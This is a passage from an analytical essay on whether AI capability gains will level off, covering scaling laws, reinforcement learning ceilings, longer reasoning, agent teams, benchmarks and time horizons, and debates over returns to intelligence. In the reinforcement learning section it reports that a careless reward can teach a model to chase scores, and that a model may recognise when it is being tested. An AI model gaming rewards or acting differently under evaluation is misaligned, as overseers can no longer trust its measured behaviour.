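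The experiment is also a poor guide to the largest models, which use about a hundred million times as much compute. A large model can absorb a lot of bad text without much harm because it has more capacity to spare than a small one. Comparing small runs also can't measure what Patel and Han think was the main benefit of better designs, which was to make huge training runs possible by preventing failures such as adjustments to the weights that grow out of control.

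If better text has driven most of the progress, the gains could end as the sceptics expect, because there is a limit to how well companies can filter a fixed collection. Patel and Han say that pretraining would stall if synthetic text turned out to be of limited use. They have no particular reason to expect that, but they did not test it.

### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

In reinforcement learning, a model typically attempts each problem several times and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps in its successful attempts. The model produces its own training text, so this stage needs problems with checkable answers more than it needs human prose.

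Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how results improve with compute, in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 mathematics problems, then measured how often it solved 1,000 others. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

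Here *R* is the share of attempts that succeed after *C* units of compute, *R*₀ is the share at the start, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*ₘ is the compute that brings half the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. In their best recipe, *B* was about 2. If a model starts at 30 percent and has a ceiling of 60 percent, the formula gives:

| Compute, in multiples of *C*ₘ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
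|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 36% | 45% | 54% | 58% | 59.5% |

Doubling the compute from 1 to 2 adds nine points, but doubling from 4 to 8 adds little more than one. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of one run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

The exact value of this ceiling applies only to one model, one set of problems and one training method, and several changes moved it, though it looks like the hard ceiling the sceptics predict.

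| Change | Effect on the ceiling |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Rose from 52% to 61% |
| A different rule for turning rewards into adjustments | Rose by a large margin |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Rose, after a slower start |
| Larger batches of problems | Rose, after a slower start |
| A much larger model | Rose a lot, and overtook the small model with a sixth of the compute |
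| Less idle time for the chips | Hardly changed, but the model got there sooner |

The first row shows that the ceiling in a fitted curve can come from rounding error. One program wrote the model's answers and another adjusted its weights, and rounding made them compute slightly different probabilities for each token. Without the fix, researchers would have found a clear ceiling at 52 percent that had nothing to do with the limits of reinforcement learning. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined all their best choices, undoing any single one barely lowered the ceiling, so such easy repairs may be running out for this method, although a larger model would still raise the ceiling.

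A curve fitted early in training may not reveal whether a ceiling is near. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of two training runs. One was the S-curve, and the other was a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which never levels off. Both fitted almost perfectly. The team then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and programming bent toward a plateau.

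### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already does at least occasionally, just as a breeder can select only for variants that the herd carries. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training allows 16 attempts, there is a 0.16 percent chance that at least one will succeed and be rewarded.

Cheng and colleagues compared a model's answers to 240 questions before and after training. The trained model used an average of 2.7 different strategies per question, down from 3.2. But about 13 percent of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies might be new, or the original model might have used them too rarely to show up in 16 attempts.

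The team also counted how many problems a model could solve in up to 1,024 attempts. In most of their tests, especially in mathematics, training raised success on the first attempt but lowered the number of problems the model could solve within 1,024. On BoxNet, a set of puzzles that the original model rarely solved, both measures rose. Success on the first attempt went from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and success within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent. Cheng and colleagues prove that training can produce both patterns just by changing how often the model uses strategies it already has. Their proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, though, so it can't rule out that longer training creates new ones.

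Reinforcement learning also has side effects, much as selection for breast meat damaged broilers' hearts and legs. The reward is a proxy for good work, and heavy training exposes any gap between the two. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and that one careless reward can teach a model to chase scores. In an automated audit of four Claude models that went through this stage together, those built on stronger pretrained models misbehaved less. Misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence, since the largest model may also have been the best at recognising a test.

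### The price of further gains

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord estimated how much additional reinforcement learning would improve a model. He used two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first large reasoning model. One showed scores on a mathematics competition against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other showed them against the compute the model used to think about each answer. Both lines were straight on a logarithmic axis, but the one for reinforcement learning was only about half as steep. A gain that took 100 times as much compute for thinking would therefore take about 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning.

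Other researchers had estimated that 1,000 times as much thinking helped a model about as much as 100 times the training compute, which is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. Ord doubled the number of zeros in 1,000 and concluded that reinforcement learning would have to grow about a millionfold to match that step.

Companies could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning compute because they had started from almost nothing. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Increasing the reinforcement learning compute 27-fold would make the two stages roughly equal and not quite double the total compute. Another 27-fold increase would multiply the total by about 14.

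Ord's estimate is based on a few charts of one company's early models, and better methods have since gotten more performance from each unit of compute. Whatever the method, an input that starts as a tiny share of the budget can grow much faster than the budget, but only until it becomes a large share.

### More ability at the same loss

Kaplan compared models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to show how much ability reinforcement learning can add at the same pretraining loss. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 reports. The two companies' losses are not comparable.

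| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points in 11 months while the loss hardly changed. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its public index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so 22 points is more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by only 10 points, despite much more pretraining. Judging AI by pretraining alone in early 2025 would have missed most of the progress.

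Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same effect across 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's index score from its release date and the loss of the pretrained model it was built on. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so the rate of progress outside pretraining was about 52 percent of the overall rate, with a range from 35 to 75 percent.

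The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead of program code, so a focus on code is less likely to explain it. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. For example, makers of open models may train them on answers from stronger closed ones, a source of progress that the leaders don't have. Still, the result suggests that both pretraining and the later stages contributed to progress. If pretraining had stopped improving in early 2025, open models would probably have continued to improve at about half the speed.

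### Thinking for longer

Reasoning models also let companies scale the compute used for each answer. A model that writes out its intermediate steps can split a hard problem into easier ones and can detect a mistake before giving its final answer. Companies pay for this extra compute with every question, whereas they pay for training a model only once.

Longer thinking can also make answers worse. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues collected such cases in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). One test question is how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with an irrelevant probability added about the variety of one of them. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more often the irrelevant detail misled them. OpenAI's models resisted such distractions better, but tended to apply a famous puzzle's solution to a simple question that only resembled the puzzle.

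In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. They relied sensibly on hours of study when they reasoned little, but with more reasoning, some gave too much weight to things like sleep and stress, which predicted grades less well. Giving the models a few worked examples largely corrected this.

The team looked for tasks on which longer thinking would fail, so we can't infer from these cases how common the problem is. They do show that accuracy can fall as thinking time increases, whereas the smooth curves for pretraining loss have no such reversal. The cause also differs from anything that limits a brain's size, because a model can stop thinking earlier, and companies can train it to judge how much thought a question needs.

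### Teams of agents

A company can also run many copies of a model at once. The writer and technologist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that this increases speed more than intelligence. He writes that on harder problems, the gains from extra agents shrink very quickly and may stop.

Extra attempts, or extra copies of a model, help little with problems that the model can almost never solve. On BoxNet, the original model succeeded in 3.8 percent of its attempts, and 1,024 attempts at each puzzle solved only 34 percent of the puzzles. If every puzzle had been equally hard for the model, 100 attempts would have solved about 98 percent. The actual result was much lower because the model solved some puzzles often and most of them almost never.

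The speedup from dividing up work is limited too. If a share *s* of a job has to happen in order, *n* agents can finish it at most 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*) times as fast as one. When *s* is 5 percent, 100 agents are about 17 times as fast as one, and a million are only about 20 times as fast. Epoch AI similarly argues that forecasts of explosive progress in research usually ignore how much effort a field can use at once.

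Agents can also lose information by working together. *Why one AI is better than four #598* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which four agents had to reach a decision. Every agent had the facts that pointed to the wrong option, but only one or a few had the facts that pointed to the right one. With most models, the group chose correctly in 17 to 36 percent of runs, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of one newer model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, so better models may largely fix this weakness.

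Naam cites figures from OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because experiments need chips, which extra agents don't supply, and some of the tokens may have gone into designing better experiments rather than running more.

The best counterexample is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team of about 10,000 agents solved it, and Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (2026) reports that they took 88 hours. One agent would have needed a century to work the same total hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if using many agents only made the work faster, a single agent could not in practice solve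 a problem that would take it a century. Naam's distinction is sound, but it matters less when the speed-up is that large.

### A series of S-curves or a few one-time gains?

One view is that each input follows its own S-curve, but progress continues because companies move to another input when one levels off. When OpenAI's pretraining loss stalled in 2024, progress came from reinforcement learning and longer thinking instead, and in 2026 the loss began to fall quickly again. Together, these curves can look like one steady trend as long as new ones keep starting.

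Scaling one input can also increase how much a model gains from another. A larger pretrained model gets more out of reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning teaches a model to make use of longer thinking. So even if more reinforcement learning has stopped improving one model, it may still improve the next one a lot.

The other view is that each new input gives a one-time gain. A company can only once raise reinforcement learning from a few percent of its compute to half, or introduce long reasoning. The single speed-up that nostalgebraist found at each of OpenAI and Anthropic fits this view, because a lasting source of acceleration should have kept both companies speeding up.

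But after a one-time gain, scores should go back to rising at the old pace, and they had not done so by late 2026. By nostalgebraist's account, each company's scores have risen in a roughly straight line at the new, faster pace since its break, for about two years in OpenAI's case. The faster pace could still be temporary, because reinforcement learning's share of compute was probably growing for much of that time. Ivanov's figures can't show whether it is, because his formula uses a constant yearly gain and would not reveal a slowdown. It will be easier to tell once reinforcement learning's share stops growing.

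So far, people who expected new inputs have been right, and sceptics who looked at only one input have been wrong about overall progress. But the record covers only a handful of inputs over about seven years, and each was cheap to scale at first because nobody had yet spent much on it. Breeders who exhaust the variation in one herd can cross it with another, as long as there are other herds. Nobody has a list of the inputs that AI companies have yet to try. Predictions of progress for another year or two rely mostly on inputs that companies already have, but predictions of progress for decades rely on discoveries that nobody has made.

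## How lower prediction error turns into ability

Loss and brain size are both proxies for intelligence. Brain size is a weak one, accounting for only about 6 percent of the variation in people's IQ. Loss looks like a much stronger proxy at first. The table lists the losses OpenAI published for seven of its reasoning models alongside the models' scores on Epoch AI's public capability index.

| Model | Loss | Index score |
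|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 0.893 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | 156.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | 161.1 |

Each time loss falls, the score rises. The correlation is about −0.92, so loss accounts for about 85 percent of the variation in these seven scores.

The comparison makes loss look more important than it is, though, because each model is also newer than the one above it. Anything that changed steadily at OpenAI over those two years would correlate with the scores about as well. Ivanov's study of open models allowed for this and found that about half of their progress came from something other than lower loss.

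Loss has a clear advantage over brain size because it measures how well a model predicts, much like a score on one very broad test. Brain volume is a physical measurement, and its closest counterpart in a model is the number of weights. A small improvement in loss matters to the extent that it makes the model better at other tasks.

### Errors per step and the length of a task

Most useful work takes many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out how a model's accuracy at each step determines the length of task it can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *t* steps in a row right with probability *p*^*t*. It has even odds of finishing when that equals one half, which happens at

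*t* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69). At 99.9 percent accuracy, the number rises to about 693.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds | Steps at 80% odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

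Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one point to its score on single steps, but lets it finish tasks ten times as long. Someone who looks only at short tests can therefore mistake steady progress for a slowdown. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of completing a single step, and the length of task it can finish with the same chance of success doubles every year. Its accuracy per step would have to rise from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92, 96 and then 98, so the yearly gain would shrink from 21 points to 2.

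Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used much the same arithmetic in 2023 to argue that models of this kind were doomed because errors accumulate over a long answer. He is right that a model with fixed accuracy will fail at a long enough task, but accuracy has not stayed fixed.

Returns to compute still diminish under the formula, despite the paper's title. By the Chinchilla formula, each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the avoidable error. If errors per step fell at the same rate, a hundred times the compute would only double the length of task a model could complete, and going from 69 steps to 693 would take about four million times the compute. Models have improved much faster than that, so better methods and reinforcement learning must account for much of the improvement.

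### Where the assumption of independence fails

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to go right, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

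All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, the chance that the best model, with 32 billion weights, had made no mistakes fell below 50 percent. A constant accuracy of about 95 percent per turn would produce that result. The model's first-turn accuracy was clearly higher than that, so its accuracy must have dropped in later turns.

To find out why, the team edited the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. When the record had no mistakes, the largest models they tried were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the models made, and increasing model size did not prevent this. This makes sense because the models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and a list full of errors is most likely to continue with another error.

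Reasoning models did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. So a later training stage fixed a fault that scaling pretraining had not fixed.

The team also measured how many additions a model could do in one go with at least 80 percent success. Without writing out any steps, even very large models could do only a few. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and GPT-5 completed 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's figure would mean about one mistake in 9,800 additions.

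Real tasks break the assumption in other ways too. If 30 percent of tasks contain a step that the model can't do, better accuracy on the routine steps will never raise its success rate above 70 percent, so the formula overestimates its success. The formula underestimates success when the model tests and corrects its own work. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. I would therefore trust the formula to explain why small gains can matter, but not to forecast success.

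### Sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected tasks that small models failed almost completely but larger ones could suddenly do, such as adding three-digit numbers. They called these abilities emergent. If abilities really appear without warning, a smooth loss curve is little help in predicting them.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that most of the suddenness came from how the tests were scored. Many tests give no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, so a model that slowly gets better at each digit of a five-digit answer can appear to improve suddenly.

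| Accuracy per digit | 50% | 70% | 90% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer right | 3% | 17% | 59% | 90% |

When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, scores rose gradually instead of jumping. On one large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

This explains the jumps, but they still matter, because someone who needs a sum, a proof or a working program usually needs all of it to be right. Usefulness can therefore rise suddenly even when the underlying skill does not. Some skills may also appear while the average loss barely changes, like the rare tasks that only Huang and colleagues' larger models learned. For both reasons, a score that stays near zero is poor evidence of a limit.

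### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The sceptics' claim that a bigger brain would at some point stop being a better one has a direct counterpart in machine learning, where larger models do worse on some tasks. Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest to find such tasks and published 11 of them in 2023. In one, models were given a description of a bet and its outcome, and had to answer whether taking the bet had been a good decision. Larger models were more likely to base their answer on the outcome. Another task called for a famous saying with a changed ending, and larger models were more likely to give the memorised ending.

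Most of these declines did not last. A team at Google tried the 11 tasks on a model trained with five times as much compute as any in the contest. Scores still declined steadily on only four tasks, and on six they rose again at the largest size. GPT-4 then answered all the questions about bets correctly. A likely explanation is that medium-sized models had learned a shortcut, such as reciting the saying, but had not yet learned when to ignore it.

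So a downward trend across one year's models did not predict what the next year's models would do. The same could in principle be true of brains, but nobody has bred guppies long enough to find out whether it is.

### When a test runs out

No score can go above 100 percent, so scores level off as models approach full marks, whatever happens to ability. A common formula for test scores shows how. If ability and difficulty are on the same scale,

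score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose a model gains one unit of ability every year and takes an easy test (difficulty 0) and a hard one (difficulty 4).

| Ability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Hard test | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% |

Ability rose by the same amount every year, but scores on the easy test have nearly stopped rising while scores on the hard one are rising faster. A plateau is evidence of a limit on ability only if scores also level off on tests where they are still far below the maximum.

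Faulty questions can produce a plateau below 100 percent. If the answer key is wrong for 2 percent of the questions, a perfect model will level off at 98 percent. METR (2026) points out that on such a test, the length of task that a model completes 99 percent of the time would come out as zero for every model. Measuring this length properly would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths. The independence formula predicts that it is about 69 times shorter than the length a model completes half the time, but nobody can check this with present tests.

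When a model can solve nearly everything on a test, its score can become very uncertain instead of levelling off. In early 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the model had nearly used up METR's tasks, so testers couldn't tell whether it could only just solve them or was far more capable. In January Cotra had guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that forecast much too low.

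### Is scaling dying slowly?

Sara Hooker, who used to lead research at the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2025 essay on the "slow death of scaling" that it is becoming harder to predict a model's ability from its size. Small models now often beat much larger ones on public tests.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, checked this on thousands of models with public weights. To find out what a good developer could achieve, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models of a given size would beat. The table shows their estimates for models with 13 billion weights at the start and end of the period from 2022 to 2026.

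| Test | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition mathematics) | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 15% | 52% |

Whether scale still matters depends on the test. Small models have nearly caught up with the best in mathematics, but larger models still have a clear lead on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. This may be because a model needs much more room to store facts than to store a method of solving equations.

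Even the mathematics result is weaker evidence for Hooker than it looks. Small models already scored only six points below the maximum, so larger ones had little room to improve. When Zhang and colleagues converted the scores to odds, which magnify differences between high scores, extra size had a larger effect in mathematics than on MMLU-Pro.

Training a small model can take more compute than training a larger one. A model with 13 billion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens uses about four times as much compute as Chinchilla, which had five times as many weights. When such a model outperforms an older and larger one, the reason may be that it was trained with more compute.

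Another possible explanation is that test questions leaked into the training text. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models released after a 2025 mathematics competition did better on it than their scores on an older test would predict. They found no clear sign of this, though they could have missed a modest effect.

Hooker is right that size is a poor guide to how a particular model will score. Zhang and colleagues found that models that had only been pretrained often scored lower than others that had used less compute. But the best scores developers reached after the later training stages rose much more consistently with compute. On four of the six tests, the limits fitted to older models also held for newer ones, and the share of new models that beat them stayed within 2 percentage points of what the team expected. In mathematics, the best scores for a given amount of compute kept rising,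 which again suggests better methods.

The team also split the differences between models into components. Three of them accounted for about 95 percent of the variation across the six tests, but only the largest rose clearly with compute. More compute seems to improve one broad ability. This is somewhat like how people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others.

### The capability index

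Epoch AI's index combines many tests of different difficulty into one scale, so it can still measure progress after models reach the top scores on some of them. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the best models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this speed-up was real. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to older models' results and checked how well each predicted newer ones. They used four measures: the index, METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics tests and a programming test called WeirdML. On the first three, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

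WeirdML showed no speed-up. It allows a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models for such conditions with reinforcement learning. Its results also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a speed-up would have been hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

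The size of the speed-up depends on where the analyst divides the data. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI split the index at April 2024 and found that it rose about 8 points a year before then and 15 after, a little less than double. For time horizons, Epoch AI found an acceleration of only 40 percent, in October 2024.

The index also follows whichever company is ahead, which can hide changes within each company. Nostalgebraist found that OpenAI sped up once, in 2024, and Anthropic once, in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores show the speed-up at Anthropic, whose best models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 22 a year from there to Claude Fable 5. Nostalgebraist sees no sign that the whole field has doubled its speed twice, which would make its progress four times as fast now as in 2023.

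A single speed-up at each company is weaker evidence of runaway progress than two speed-ups across the whole field, but it isn't evidence of a plateau either. On Anthropic's own version of the index, an unreleased model scores 186.3 and the best public model scores 179.4. Lifland (2026) notes in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that this gap is about as large as the one between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

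### Time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, then fitting a curve to show how the model's success rate falls on tasks that take people longer. METR (2026) reports that in the original data from March 2025, the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means it a little more than tripled each year.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the figures in November with longer and harder tasks. Time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase a year. Public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

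Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but a time horizon of 27 hours does not mean a model can do every job that takes a person 27 hours.

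The hours are rough. In the January 2026 version, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

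The doubling time could also be biased. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and time horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. METR has not published the data needed to check this.

### The problem of units

The time a task takes people is not a consistent measure of how hard it is for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take people with how hard they were for 26 models. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the time by ten.

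This makes the rise in time horizon from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 look less impressive, because most of it fell within that range. It does not explain the fast growth since then, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time.

The index has a similar problem. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but cautions that other things people care about may not rise linearly with it. When the index came out, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so steady gains on the index meant exponential growth in the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling about every 4.3 months, close to METR's figure.

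Intelligence has no natural unit, so neither chart is the correct measure of progress. If ability were proportional to task length, each doubling would add as much ability in a few months as all earlier progress combined, which is hard to believe. Progress would be steady if ability were proportional to the index instead. The same problem came up with Hsu's 100 standard deviations of human intelligence.

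The choice of tests can also bend the line. Test designers began to favour long mathematics and programming problems at about the time reasoning models arrived, and those models are unusually good at them. That change could explain some of the acceleration in 2024. A simple distortion of the scale is a less likely explanation, because it should have bent every company's curve at the same score. OpenAI's curve bent between about 129 and 137 points, but Anthropic's models passed through that range without a clear bend. Tests that favour reasoning could still make each company appear to speed up when it adopted reasoning.

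Changing the units cannot turn a rising line into a flat one, as long as better models still get higher scores. A hard ceiling would therefore show up on any scale, because new models would fail to beat old ones even on tests with room for higher scores. The leading models of 2026 kept beating their predecessors on such tests, so they had not reached a ceiling. A change of units can, however, make diminishing returns appear or disappear. Anyone who claims that each step now brings less has to name what they are measuring, such as money saved, diseases cured or theorems proved, because "intelligence" is not specific enough.

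## Whether greater intelligence keeps bringing greater results

A drug company wants working drugs, not higher test scores. The last link in the chain, *h*, turns intelligence into such results, and it could level off while models keep getting more intelligent. The sceptics would then be right in practice, even if no model had reached a limit on its intelligence.

### Chollet's case that the brain is not the bottleneck

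François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued for such a limit in "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017). An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is skill at particular problems, so a mind works well only in a situation that suits it. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days.
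2. Most human ability comes from outside the brain, from language, books and tools. Children who grow up in the wild never acquire it.
3. If brains were the main thing holding people back, those with extraordinary IQs would have extraordinary power over the world, and mostly they don't.
4. So a superhuman brain in today's world would achieve little more than a clever person does, and progress will continue at the pace of civilisation as a whole.

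Boaz (2017) agrees in *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* that intelligence alone has rarely made anyone influential. William James Sidis, for example, was a child prodigy who entered Harvard at 11 but spent much of his adult life in clerical jobs.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) Chollet had supported step 1 with a theorem that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that most of those possible problems have no pattern at all, whereas the real world is full of patterns. Take a simple rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next toss this chance of heads:

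(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule puts the chance of heads at 151/227, or about 67 percent. It soon predicts almost any biased coin well and loses little accuracy on a fair one. A person is more general than the rule, because they would also notice a coin repeating heads, tails, tails, while the rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads. So some minds are more general than others in a world with patterns, and the theorem doesn't show that human minds are the most general possible.

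Yudkowsky disputes step 3, arguing that people differ too little for the comparison to be very informative. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. By the same reasoning, someone who had studied only chimpanzees might have concluded that no ape would ever walk on the Moon. This objection removes Chollet's evidence, but it doesn't show that a far more intelligent mind would achieve far more.

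Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of Go. After three days of playing against itself, it was better than any human, although human players had centuries of shared knowledge to learn from. But Go can be simulated entirely on a computer, so the program could play millions of games without waiting for anything in the outside world. A biologist studying how cells age has to wait for experiments on real cells.

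Chollet claims that scientific progress has been roughly linear, and that physicists achieved no more from 1950 to 2000 than in the half-century before. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent decades but blames bureaucracy. Boaz disagrees, arguing that scientists keep using their discoveries to make new ones faster. If Chollet is right about the pace, returns to research have diminished, since the later period had far more scientists. But that would be evidence about adding people of ordinary intelligence, and adding smarter ones might have a different effect.

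### Many kinds of intelligence, each with a maximum

Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects to the word "smarter" because he sees intelligence as a bundle of many abilities. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do, yet nobody thinks squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly expects trade-offs between abilities, so he thinks a mind that did everything would do each thing worse than a specialist. He also argues that each ability must have a maximum, because no known physical quantity is infinite, and asks what evidence we have that humans haven't already reached it.

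Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replies in CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that "better" can have a clear meaning even when an activity takes several skills. Playing centre field in baseball does, and any major-league player is better than Felten at all of them. Machines could likewise surpass people in one ability after another without being unlimited in any.

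Kelly's point about infinity has the same weakness as the claim that every property meets a limit, because neither shows where the limit is. Yudkowsky calls this mistake "bounded, therefore harmless". For example, a supernova's heat is finite, but a fireproof suit still won't protect anyone from it.

Kelly has a better argument, which works even if intelligence has no limit: progress takes experiments as well as thinking. He calls the belief that only a lack of thinking holds progress back "thinkism". Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can replace some experiments, but they run faster than reality only because they leave things out, and someone has to check them against the real system.

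### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put a similar idea in economic terms in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes the central passage. In economics, the marginal return to labour or land is the extra output from one more unit. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests similarly asking how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, and how soon.

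The table lists the five limiting factors that padrian2s, in *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, takes from the essay, with an example of each.

| Factor | Example | How more intelligence could help |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments take time | A drug trial follows patients for years | Finding an early sign that predicts the outcome |
| Data is missing | No instrument has measured the effect | Designing a better instrument |
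| The system is too complex | Weather months ahead | Very little |
| People have to agree | A regulator reviews a new drug | Preparing clearer evidence |
| Physical laws | No signal can outrun light | Not at all |

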